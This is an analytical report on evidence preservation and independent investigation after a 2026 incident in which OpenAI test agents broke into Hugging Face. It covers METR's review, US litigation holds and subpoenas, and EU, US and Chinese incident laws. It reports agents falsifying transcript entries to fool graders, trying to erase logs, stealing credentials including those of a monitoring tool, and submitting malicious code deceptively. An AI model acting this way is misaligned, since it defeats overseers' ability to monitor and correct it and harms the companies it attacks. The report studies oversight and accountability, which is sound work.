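The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. METR therefore estimated them from timestamps that agents happened to encounter, such as those in web server replies, and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

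The result appears good enough for a chronology. According to METR, the agents discovered the credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July, first stole files from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July, and first ran their own commands there at around 16:00. OpenAI gives the times as 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. The two accounts are not fully independent, because METR took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. They also differ on the first find of credentials, where METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI lists fourteen.

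### Entries that the agents falsified

Some agents altered the record of their own actions. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a false command or result. METR found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the set. All were small tests and easy to spot.

The falsification did less damage because the preparations for a falsified entry remained visible in the transcript and the agents showed no sign of trying to disguise their written reasoning. An investigator who reads the reasoning alongside the actions can therefore catch this kind of falsification. METR could not exclude subtler cases, which would be harder to detect. Many agents also aimed to erase entries. METR saw none succeed by 13 July, but could not rule out that some did later, when the agents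 controlled more of OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas METR states that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts it reviewed. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors read a separate log that the agents could not reach, but neither report explains the difference. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report was outside METR's remit.

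The disagreement matters for deciding what evidence a company must keep. A log of the commands the machines actually executed, stored where no agent can write, would let an investigator check a transcript that an agent may have altered.

### What OpenAI allowed the investigators to see

The investigation team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

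- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the design of the test contributed.

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The test was therefore the only cause the team could investigate directly.

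OpenAI also set the dates the team could examine. Fortune (2026) reported that the team could look only at material from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal window as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The window left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the events of 19 July, when agents became administrators of a computing cluster inside OpenAI.

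The team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. It could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

| Visit | Material | What METR could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 transcripts, with time to test it | The set contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
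| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier set | A nearly complete sequence of events, and the falsified entries |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR sampled board messages about the attack, it could trace only three of 15 to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied the 1,196 transcripts, selecting every ExploitGym transcript from those dates that mentioned the board's location. An outsider can understand and check that rule much more easily than a selection built from many search terms.

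Nothing indicates that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead. OpenAI was still investigating, and on 3 August METR had offered to proceed without broader data as long as its report described the gap. OpenAI accepted the offer to save time, then changed its mind after reading a draft that described how much might be missing. The draft gave METR some leverage that the agreement had not. If the work had stopped after two days as planned, the published report would have been based on about 30% of the activity and would not have mentioned falsified entries.

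OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, which an outsider would need to judge the cause. METR could tell readers about this, and it opens its report by assuring them that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

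### Why a locked model leaves the cause open

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the model. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and that even its own researchers could not use it.

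This was sound preservation, and there were obvious safety reasons for it. But METR could not run the model, and transcripts can seldom show what would have happened under other conditions. The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published a post on how to investigate an AI system's tendencies after an incident. According to The Decoder, METR asked for four things in the post: the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data. For deeper investigations, it suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. In the OpenAI case, METR interviewed nine researchers and received nearly complete transcripts for one week.

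The evidence supports several explanations of the attack, which may all be partly right:

- *Impossible tasks.* No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.
- *Training for persistence.* Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work.
- *Earlier experience.* The research model had trained during the weeks when other agents were already using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach the internet.
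- *Training for teamwork.* OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so agents may have treated messages on the board as legitimate instructions.

Investigators could distinguish between these possible causes by running the model again with only solvable tasks, or with the message board hidden, to see whether it still tried to break out. They could also repeat the test with a checkpoint from before May. If the old checkpoint behaved just as badly, the model's experience with the early boards would be a less likely cause. GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor substitute for the model in these tests because it had different training and played a small part in the attack.

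OpenAI examined some of these questions itself, using records that METR did not have. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that unauthorised probing of infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products, but it does not name the model it tested. Both findings are plausible, and the first reflects badly on OpenAI, but outsiders cannot verify either.

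To rerun the incident, investigators would need the model weights and a copy of the research environment where the agents worked. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment. Recreating it would require the test's configuration, the version of Artifactory used at the time and the contents of the board at a chosen moment. The rerun would have to take place on machines with no route to the internet.

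### Reading the evidence with one of the models involved

These transcripts were too long for people to read in full without help. If each contained 5 million tokens, they totaled 6.5 billion, which would take one person about 160 years to read at an ordinary speed in normal working hours. METR therefore did most of the reading with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that had also taken part in the attack.

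The analysis agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description.

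METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it. It had no specific evidence of this, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. This doubt matters most where the model searched for something and reported finding little. For example, METR found very few signs that the attackers wanted to deceive humans, but that conclusion depends heavily on the model's searches. The finding that many agents joined the attack is more reliable because the message board also supports it.

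The investigators also depended on OpenAI for computing power. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts during the inquiry. On the same assumption of 5 million tokens each, these searches would have taken more than 32 hours at OpenAI's first speed limit, and just over three hours at the limit it allowed on the last visit, which was ten times higher. A company could comply fully with a request for records and still make the records almost unusable by keeping such a limit low.

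Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off.

Hugging Face's solution would have helped METR too. Investigators could bring another developer's model into the company's secure environment and have it reread a random sample of the transcripts. They could then examine the transcripts on which the two models disagreed. Agreement would not prove the analysis right, because models share some weaknesses.

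### Whether the terms were too narrow

Critics welcomed the investigation but thought the team was far too small and the questions too limited. In particular, they asked why no outsider had examined the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR's list of excluded topics largely supports their criticism. Its report gives strong evidence about what the agents did during one week, but little about whether OpenAI could have prevented it or whether other models behave the same way.

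METR called the exercise a strong precedent for independent investigations. OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way, and repeatedly supplied more data when they asked. If OpenAI had published only its own report, readers would have had no second account to compare it with and could not have found the discrepancies described above.

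METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of the company's models, but it also worried that developers would stop inviting outsiders if the experience went badly for them. It acknowledges that this concern influenced judgement calls during the drafting, editing and redaction of its report, but it stands by its findings. METR deserves credit for admitting this, though readers cannot tell which passages those judgement calls affected.

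Investigators can reasonably worry about losing access while it is voluntary, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse the next investigation. That doesn't justify accepting narrow terms permanently. If companies had to admit investigators after any serious incident, investigators could publish a critical report without losing future access, and they would have less reason to soften it.

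Legislators also rely on what such investigators learn. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). For this incident, much of the independent evidence about the agents' reasoning came from six days of access that OpenAI could have refused.

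### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to a broader investigation of incidents involving its own models. During cybersecurity tests, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic states that METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks.

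These terms address two of the main complaints about the OpenAI investigation. Transcripts from other periods let METR look for a wider pattern, and eight weeks give humans more time to check what AI agents report. The agreement is also some evidence against the fear that public criticism deters companies from accepting such investigations, since Anthropic signed it after critics had attacked OpenAI's terms. One company's decision cannot settle that question, especially as Anthropic may have wanted to compare well with a competitor.

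METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic, which concern the company's August risk report rather than these incidents but show how much the terms can vary even between one company and one investigator. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

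That right places little burden on a company and would be easy to include in an advance agreement. It lets readers tell whether the company removed a trade secret or the evidence behind a conclusion. The length of an investigation is harder to protect. Anthropic and METR can extend theirs only if both agree, so Anthropic could let it end after eight weeks even if METR still had unanswered questions.

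## Preservation letters and court orders in the United States

OpenAI could have refused METR access, but American law did not allow it to delete the transcripts. A company that can foresee a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence, even if no statute mentions AI and no judge has ordered it to. Courts developed this duty case by case, long before anyone stored evidence on a computer.

### When the duty begins

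The duty to preserve evidence arises when a party knows, or reasonably should know, that litigation is coming. According to Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, a claim letter or a demand can trigger the duty, as can a cease-and-desist letter in some contexts. The company should then issue a litigation hold, an internal instruction that suspends the deletion of anything potentially relevant. Its own lawyers decide what the hold covers, and outsiders usually learn much later whether they decided well.

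OpenAI could foresee litigation over the July 2026 attack by 20 July at the latest, when it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. It is harder to argue that the duty to preserve evidence existed on 5 July, when staff found an unauthorised administrator account on the company's own systems, because OpenAI then knew of no outsider with a reason to sue. The 5 July discovery would have been the better trigger for a safety investigation, but it may have had no legal effect.

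A preservation letter sets a clear date after which the recipient can hardly claim that it did not expect a dispute. Its opponents can also more easily present any later deletion as deliberate.

### What a court can do about lost evidence

Destroying or altering evidence that one had a duty to keep is called spoliation. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information. The rule does not itself create a duty to preserve, as Grimm (2015) notes in a summary for the Federal Judicial Center, and relies on the older common-law duty. Before it can act, a court has to find that:

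1. the party should have preserved the information because litigation was under way or foreseeable;
2. the information was lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it;
3. nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other.

The available sanctions then depend on harm and intent.

| Further finding | What the court may do |
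|---|---|
| The loss did not harm the other side's case | Nothing under this rule |
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the information | Presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party |

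The intent requirement dates from 2015. Before then, several federal appeals courts had accepted that negligence could be enough for a jury to assume that missing evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. The stricter test applies only to electronic information, according to the article, so the old law still covers physical objects. The drafters' notes, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, attribute excessive spending on preservation to the courts' differing standards.

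For AI incidents the change weakens the deterrent considerably, because almost all the evidence is electronic. A developer that carelessly lets damaging logs expire may have to compensate for the harm to its opponent's case, which could hurt it less than the logs would have. Intent is difficult to prove, as the Tesla case showed. Courts must find harm before they impose even the milder measures, and a plaintiff will struggle to show what was in files that only the developer ever read. Federal criminal law allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, but prosecutors must also prove intent.

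### The letter of 3 August

Three weeks after Hugging Face cut off the attackers, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and information, including all materials on eleven subjects:

1. the intrusion into Hugging Face, including other accounts and services used in it;
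2. how OpenAI discovered the intrusion;
3. the "pre-release model" involved;
4. OpenAI's internal reviews, investigations and public statements;
5. other cases in which models found and used publicly exposed credentials;
6. past and current tests of advanced hacking ability, including every use of ExploitGym;
7. earlier intrusions by OpenAI models or agents;
8. notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, and OpenAI's response;
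9. policies and oversight meant to make its model tests safe;
10. complaints and recommendations about further safeguards;
11. the staff involved in any of these matters or aware of them.

The attorneys general warned that failure to act immediately could lead to spoliation sanctions if litigation followed. Their letter did not require OpenAI to disclose anything, although the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) presents it as a demand for transparency.

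The letter had to be based on press reports and the two companies' own statements. It said, for example, that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, but METR later found that this was not their main aim. The mistake did no harm because the letter's categories were so broad. Categories 1 and 3 alone would cover the transcripts, the message boards and probably the training history of the research model, none of which the letter names.

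Such broad requests are hard to follow, however, because a company cannot sensibly stop deleting everything that relates "in any way" to the safety of its tests. Its lawyers have to narrow the request themselves, and nobody outside the company sees how. A short technical list naming transcripts, checkpoints, server disks and job records would be easier to obey and check.

The letter also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it showed it could run them safely. That was a reasonable precaution, but investigators would need the same kind of test to find out why the research model attacked. A future letter should make an exception for supervised reruns.

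### Alabama's subpoena

A subpoena is a formal legal demand for evidence, so it carries more weight than a letter. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated 20 August, made sixteen requests and gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer them. It forbade OpenAI to destroy or lose any relevant document and required the company to tell the office immediately if one was destroyed or lost. For each document that no longer existed, OpenAI had to state who destroyed it, when, how and why. Someone at the company also had to swear that the search was complete and that nobody had concealed or altered anything.

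The duty to report a loss immediately is the most useful of these terms. In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side may discover a gap months later, when any second copy is also gone. Immediate notice could give an investigator time to ask a cloud provider or another affected company for its records. But the company can only report a loss it notices, and an automatic reset can make that unlikely.

The instructions for delivering the evidence were designed for letters and email. OpenAI had to supply documents as black-and-white page images, 8.5 by 11 inches, showing how each would look if printed, along with a searchable text file. The required data fields include the blind-copy recipients of emails and the reminder times of meetings, but not the model version, the random seed or the tools an agent could use.

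If the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR read averaged 5 million tokens, they would fill about 8.7 million such pages at 3,000 characters a page. The text files would at least let Alabama search them, but an investigator also needs to follow a message from one agent's transcript to the board and into another agent's transcript, which is slow to do with pages. Databases were an exception, and OpenAI had to deliver them in their original format with their functions intact. Transcripts would fit that exception much better than the general rule. Alabama could also agree to other formats.

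The subpoena also asks for a digital fingerprint of each file, but OpenAI would compute it only while preparing the files for delivery.

### Do "all materials" include the model itself?

Both the letter and the subpoena ask for all materials relating to the unreleased model, but neither mentions its weights. The case for including the weights is fairly strong. Alabama defines a document as any record "of whatever nature", however stored. It also uses the federal definition of a writing, which covers numbers set down in any form, and weights are numbers in a file. Rule 34, which governs requests for evidence in federal lawsuits, also covers "data or data compilations" in any medium from which someone can obtain information.

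However, a lawyer could argue that materials "relating to" a model are materials about it, just as papers relating to a car do not include the car. Alabama's subpoena defines "Document" at length but not "materials", the word it uses in its request about the model. No court appears to have decided whether such wording covers model weights. A careful company would keep the weights anyway because storage costs little, and OpenAI had already secured its research model's weights before the letter arrived.

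Producing the weights is riskier than producing emails, because OpenAI's model had just attacked another company and a stolen copy could attack someone else. Read literally, Alabama's request would have OpenAI put the weights on an external hard drive and send it to an office in Montgomery. Alabama surely did not expect this, but its instructions offer no alternative, such as examining the model on OpenAI's premises.

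Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party inspect, test or sample evidence as well as copy it, so a federal judge could order a developer to run a preserved model on questions the plaintiffs choose. The judge would still have to decide who supervises the test, which machines it runs on, and what software surrounds the model.

Alabama also treats every non-identical version of a document as a separate document and asks for all earlier versions. For a model, that would mean every surviving checkpoint. An agreement made in advance could instead specify weekly checkpoints, which would usually be enough to find when a behaviour appeared.

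### What the states say they received

In September, after Alabama's deadline had passed, the state's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said that OpenAI had not turned over everything the state had subpoenaed (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Other states then issued their own subpoenas. California's attorney general announced one at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and Baker (2026) reported another in early November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

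California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

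These are one side's allegations, and seven weeks is a short time to answer a large subpoena. If the allegations are roughly right, OpenAI gave far more to METR, which asked for material but had no power to punish the company, than to a state that had that power. A company's lawyers have good reason to give a likely plaintiff as little as the law allows.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. METR's terms had excluded this wider pattern of incidents.

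As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have issued any preservation or discovery order in the California suit. Because the case is in San Francisco Superior Court, state law rather than Rule 37(e) will govern any dispute over lost evidence.

### The New York order to keep ChatGPT logs

A judge did intervene in an earlier case against OpenAI. The New York Times sued in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train language models, and other publishers and writers brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence of how it used their work, but OpenAI kept deleting conversations under its normal policy, which removed a chat within 30 days of a user's request.

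On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days, saying it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, summarise her approach as preserving first and arguing later.

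The two sides then negotiated narrower terms, which the court approved on 9 October:

- OpenAI's duty to keep setting aside new logs ended as of 26 September.
- It had to retain the logs it had already segregated.
- The terms excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
- OpenAI would continue to preserve data from certain accounts, which the parties identified by their internet domains.

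The broad duty lasted about four and a half months. It began more than sixteen months after the Times sued, so this kind of protection can come late even when a lawsuit is already under way.

### Does broad preservation harm privacy?

OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices and conflicted with privacy laws around the world. The objection deserves weight because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and many of the conversations they deleted had nothing to do with newspaper articles. Stored conversations that users believed were deleted also attract thieves and other litigants.

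A court can limit preservation to certain records and a fixed period, and have the company store them separately. The October terms largely did this, which suggests that the conflict is manageable. But they came only after OpenAI had set aside months of conversations, and ending the duty did not give those users the deletion they had asked for. Storing records separately limits who can read them, but a court could still order their disclosure later.

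A dispute over a sample of logs soon showed that this was a real prospect. The publishers first sought 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that nearly all the rest were irrelevant. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, so OpenAI had kept these chats independently of the preservation order. Removing names helps protect users, but people often identify themselves in what they type.

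How much user data to preserve after an AI incident depends on what investigators need to learn. A random sample works well for estimating how often a model does something. In a sample of 20 million conversations, a behaviour that occurs once in a million should appear about 20 times. But the sample would have about a 98% chance of missing an event that occurs once in a billion conversations. Investigating a single grave event requires complete records for a few accounts, similar to the account-based preservation in the October terms. Neither purpose requires keeping everybody's deleted chats for long, though a brief pause on all deletion may be justified while investigators work out which accounts matter.

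The privacy objection is much weaker for an incident inside a laboratory. The July 2026 transcripts recorded test agents, and the personal data in them was mostly stolen credentials and whatever the agents took from other companies.

The European exclusion was sensible in a copyright case, where the publishers could learn what they needed from American users. In an incident that harmed people in France or Britain, the same exclusion would leave out the evidence closest to the victims, and European authorities would have to require its preservation.

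### How far this route can go

These legal tools need no new law and can be used quickly once an incident is public. The fifteen states wrote to OpenAI thirteen days after it disclosed its part in the attack, and Alabama issued its subpoena seventeen days later. A company also has more reason to preserve evidence when failing to do so could lose it a case or send someone to prison than when it has only made a voluntary promise.

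The law requires preservation only once someone can foresee a dispute. It does not require a developer to turn on logging beforehand or to keep ordinary logs for a minimum period. If a customer has arranged for OpenAI to store nothing, there may be no record for a later court order to preserve.

An American court can order OpenAI to preserve data stored in another country if the company controls that data. It has much less power over a foreign developer with no business in the United States. Foreign victims of an American developer depend on what American officials choose to pursue. California's complaint lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the targets of OpenAI's agents. The government concerned would want the same transcripts as California, but it is not a party to the suit.

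Liability also affects what people investigate. Lawyers need evidence of fault and damage, and may have little use for an expensive experiment on why training made a model persistent. Air accident investigators avoid this problem by keeping safety inquiries separate from lawsuits. A settlement can end a case before anyone has explained the cause, and the litigation hold generally ends with the dispute, after which the developer may delete the old checkpoints.

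## AI incident laws in Europe, the United States and China

A statute, unlike a litigation hold, can require a company to keep records before anyone foresees a lawsuit. The European Union, three American states and China have passed laws that require companies to report certain AI or cybersecurity incidents. Congress is considering more, including two House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). But a report is the company's own account of what happened, and few of these laws or bills require the company to keep the files an investigator would need to check it.

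The table puts the same five questions to each text. Its last row gives an older rule for American defence contractors, for comparison.

| Law and status | What triggers it | What the company must keep | For how long | Who holds it | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028) | Ordinary use, for logs; a serious incident, for reports | Automatic logs; technical documentation | Logs 6 months or more; documentation 10 years | Provider; deployer for its own logs | National authorities |
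| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice (in force) | A serious incident | Information gathered about the incident | 5 years or more, under the Code | Developer | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident | Text redacted from published documents; no incident evidence | 5 years | Developer | A state office receives a short report |
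| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | A critical safety incident | Audit reports, redacted text, material behind assessments | 5 years or more | Developer; licensed assessor for its own copies | Commerce Department, Attorney General, licensed assessor |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Listed behaviour, capabilities and near misses | Nothing specified | No period | Developer | Commerce Department, by inspection or subpoena |
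| China's Cybersecurity Law and 2025 reporting measures (in force) | Ordinary operation, for logs; an incident above a set size, for reports | Network logs | 6 months or more | Network operator | Cyberspace regulator and police |
| US defence contract clause (in force) | A cyber incident | Images of affected systems; monitoring data | 90 days or more after the report | Contractor | Defense Department |

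The longest retention periods in the fourth column apply to documents that describe a system or a company's safety procedures, and the shortest apply to records of what a system did. A likely reason is the emerging consensus, described in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, that frontier AI rules should focus on having developers implement and publish safety frameworks. A law built around such a framework naturally requires the company to keep the framework and the audits of it.

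### European rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor the systems in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match. For other systems, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) has to judge which events are relevant, so a log without the model's written reasoning might well comply.

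Article 19 requires the provider to keep any of these logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This documentation describes the training data and includes test results, but it does not have to contain the data or the model's weights.

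Six months is a large improvement on a 30-day default, though it would still have been too short for the New York Times case.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure.

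Paragraph 6 of that article comes closest to a rule on preserving the scene. After reporting, the provider must investigate. It may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This is useful, because it gives the authorities a chance to ask for a copy first. But the rule has several gaps:

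- It restricts investigations that alter the system. A company could argue that a security patch or a routine deletion is not an investigation.
- The provider has to inform the authorities, but does not need their consent.
- The rule protects "the AI system", which may not include the logs of other machines that the system affected.
- It applies to investigations that follow a report, and the provider may have had 15 days before that.
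- It does not bind the deployer, which may hold the only record of the prompts.

Much of the wording comes from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. It makes sense there because a manufacturer that cuts open a failed pacemaker cannot give the authorities an intact one afterwards. But a provider can copy software before changing it, so a rule for AI could simply require the copy.

A 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 was not postponed, but it probably has little effect yet because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start on those later dates. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents concentrates on which events count and how the Act's reporting duties fit with those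 in other laws.

### European rules for general-purpose models

Article 55 sets separate duties that already apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. They must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The article sets no retention period and does not list which files to keep.

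The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of this. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. An incident report under the Code should cover:

- the dates of the incident, the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events and the model involved;
- the material that shows the model's involvement;
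- an analysis of the root cause, including the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguard that failed;
- related patterns, such as near misses.

Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. They send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They keep the information they gathered for at least five years.

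The five-year rule is the strongest retention term in any of the AI laws compared here, but it applies only to what a signatory has "gathered". If OpenAI had gathered only the first set of transcripts that it showed METR, it could have let the rest expire, and most of the evidence would have been lost. A signatory has some reason to keep more, because it cannot write an honest analysis of the root cause without good logs, but it decides when that analysis is finished.

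The AI Office has legal powers to examine surviving evidence that METR lacked when OpenAI locked the research model. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

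These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Articles 55, 91 and 92 do not expressly require a developer to keep the weights of a version it has withdrawn, so the AI Office could have a right to test a model the developer has already lawfully deleted.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, treats this as an opportunity for the US government, because the AI Office may soon have information about American companies that US officials lack.

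### Did OpenAI have to report the July 2026 incident?

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. It is surprisingly hard to show that any AI law required it to.

The EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). It was a research model that OpenAI had not released. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a developer has placed on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point.

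OpenAI may still have had to report part of the incident, because a few of the agents ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. If the research model shared its base with a released model, a regulator could also argue that the Act covered both, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model with a single lifecycle. The first argument seems safer because it does not require knowing how OpenAI trained the research model. Even so, the AI Office would have to show that the break-in met the definition of a serious incident, and it caused no deaths or power cuts.

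In the United States, the answer depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident," which, according to Arnold and Llerena, is identical in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so California's matters most here. Three of the four categories in its definition require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused no such harm.

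The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena examined them in July, before OpenAI and METR had published their reports. The later evidence changes the picture somewhat:

| Condition | View in July | What later evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Possibly met; the public could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything | METR found falsified transcript entries, but few signs that agents wanted to deceive humans |
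| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably met; the test was meant to elicit hacking, not an attack on a real company | Little; the agents used channels that the test was not meant to offer |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to meet, given limited financial harm and no injuries | The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and obtained secrets inside OpenAI |

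The secrets are also relevant to the first condition. Constantin reports from OpenAI's account that the agents read 956 of them, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Having those credentials is closer to subverting the monitor than anything the public knew about in July, although it is not the same as disabling it. The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it first appeared, but it could still fail on the third condition because the statute does not define how much additional risk is "material".

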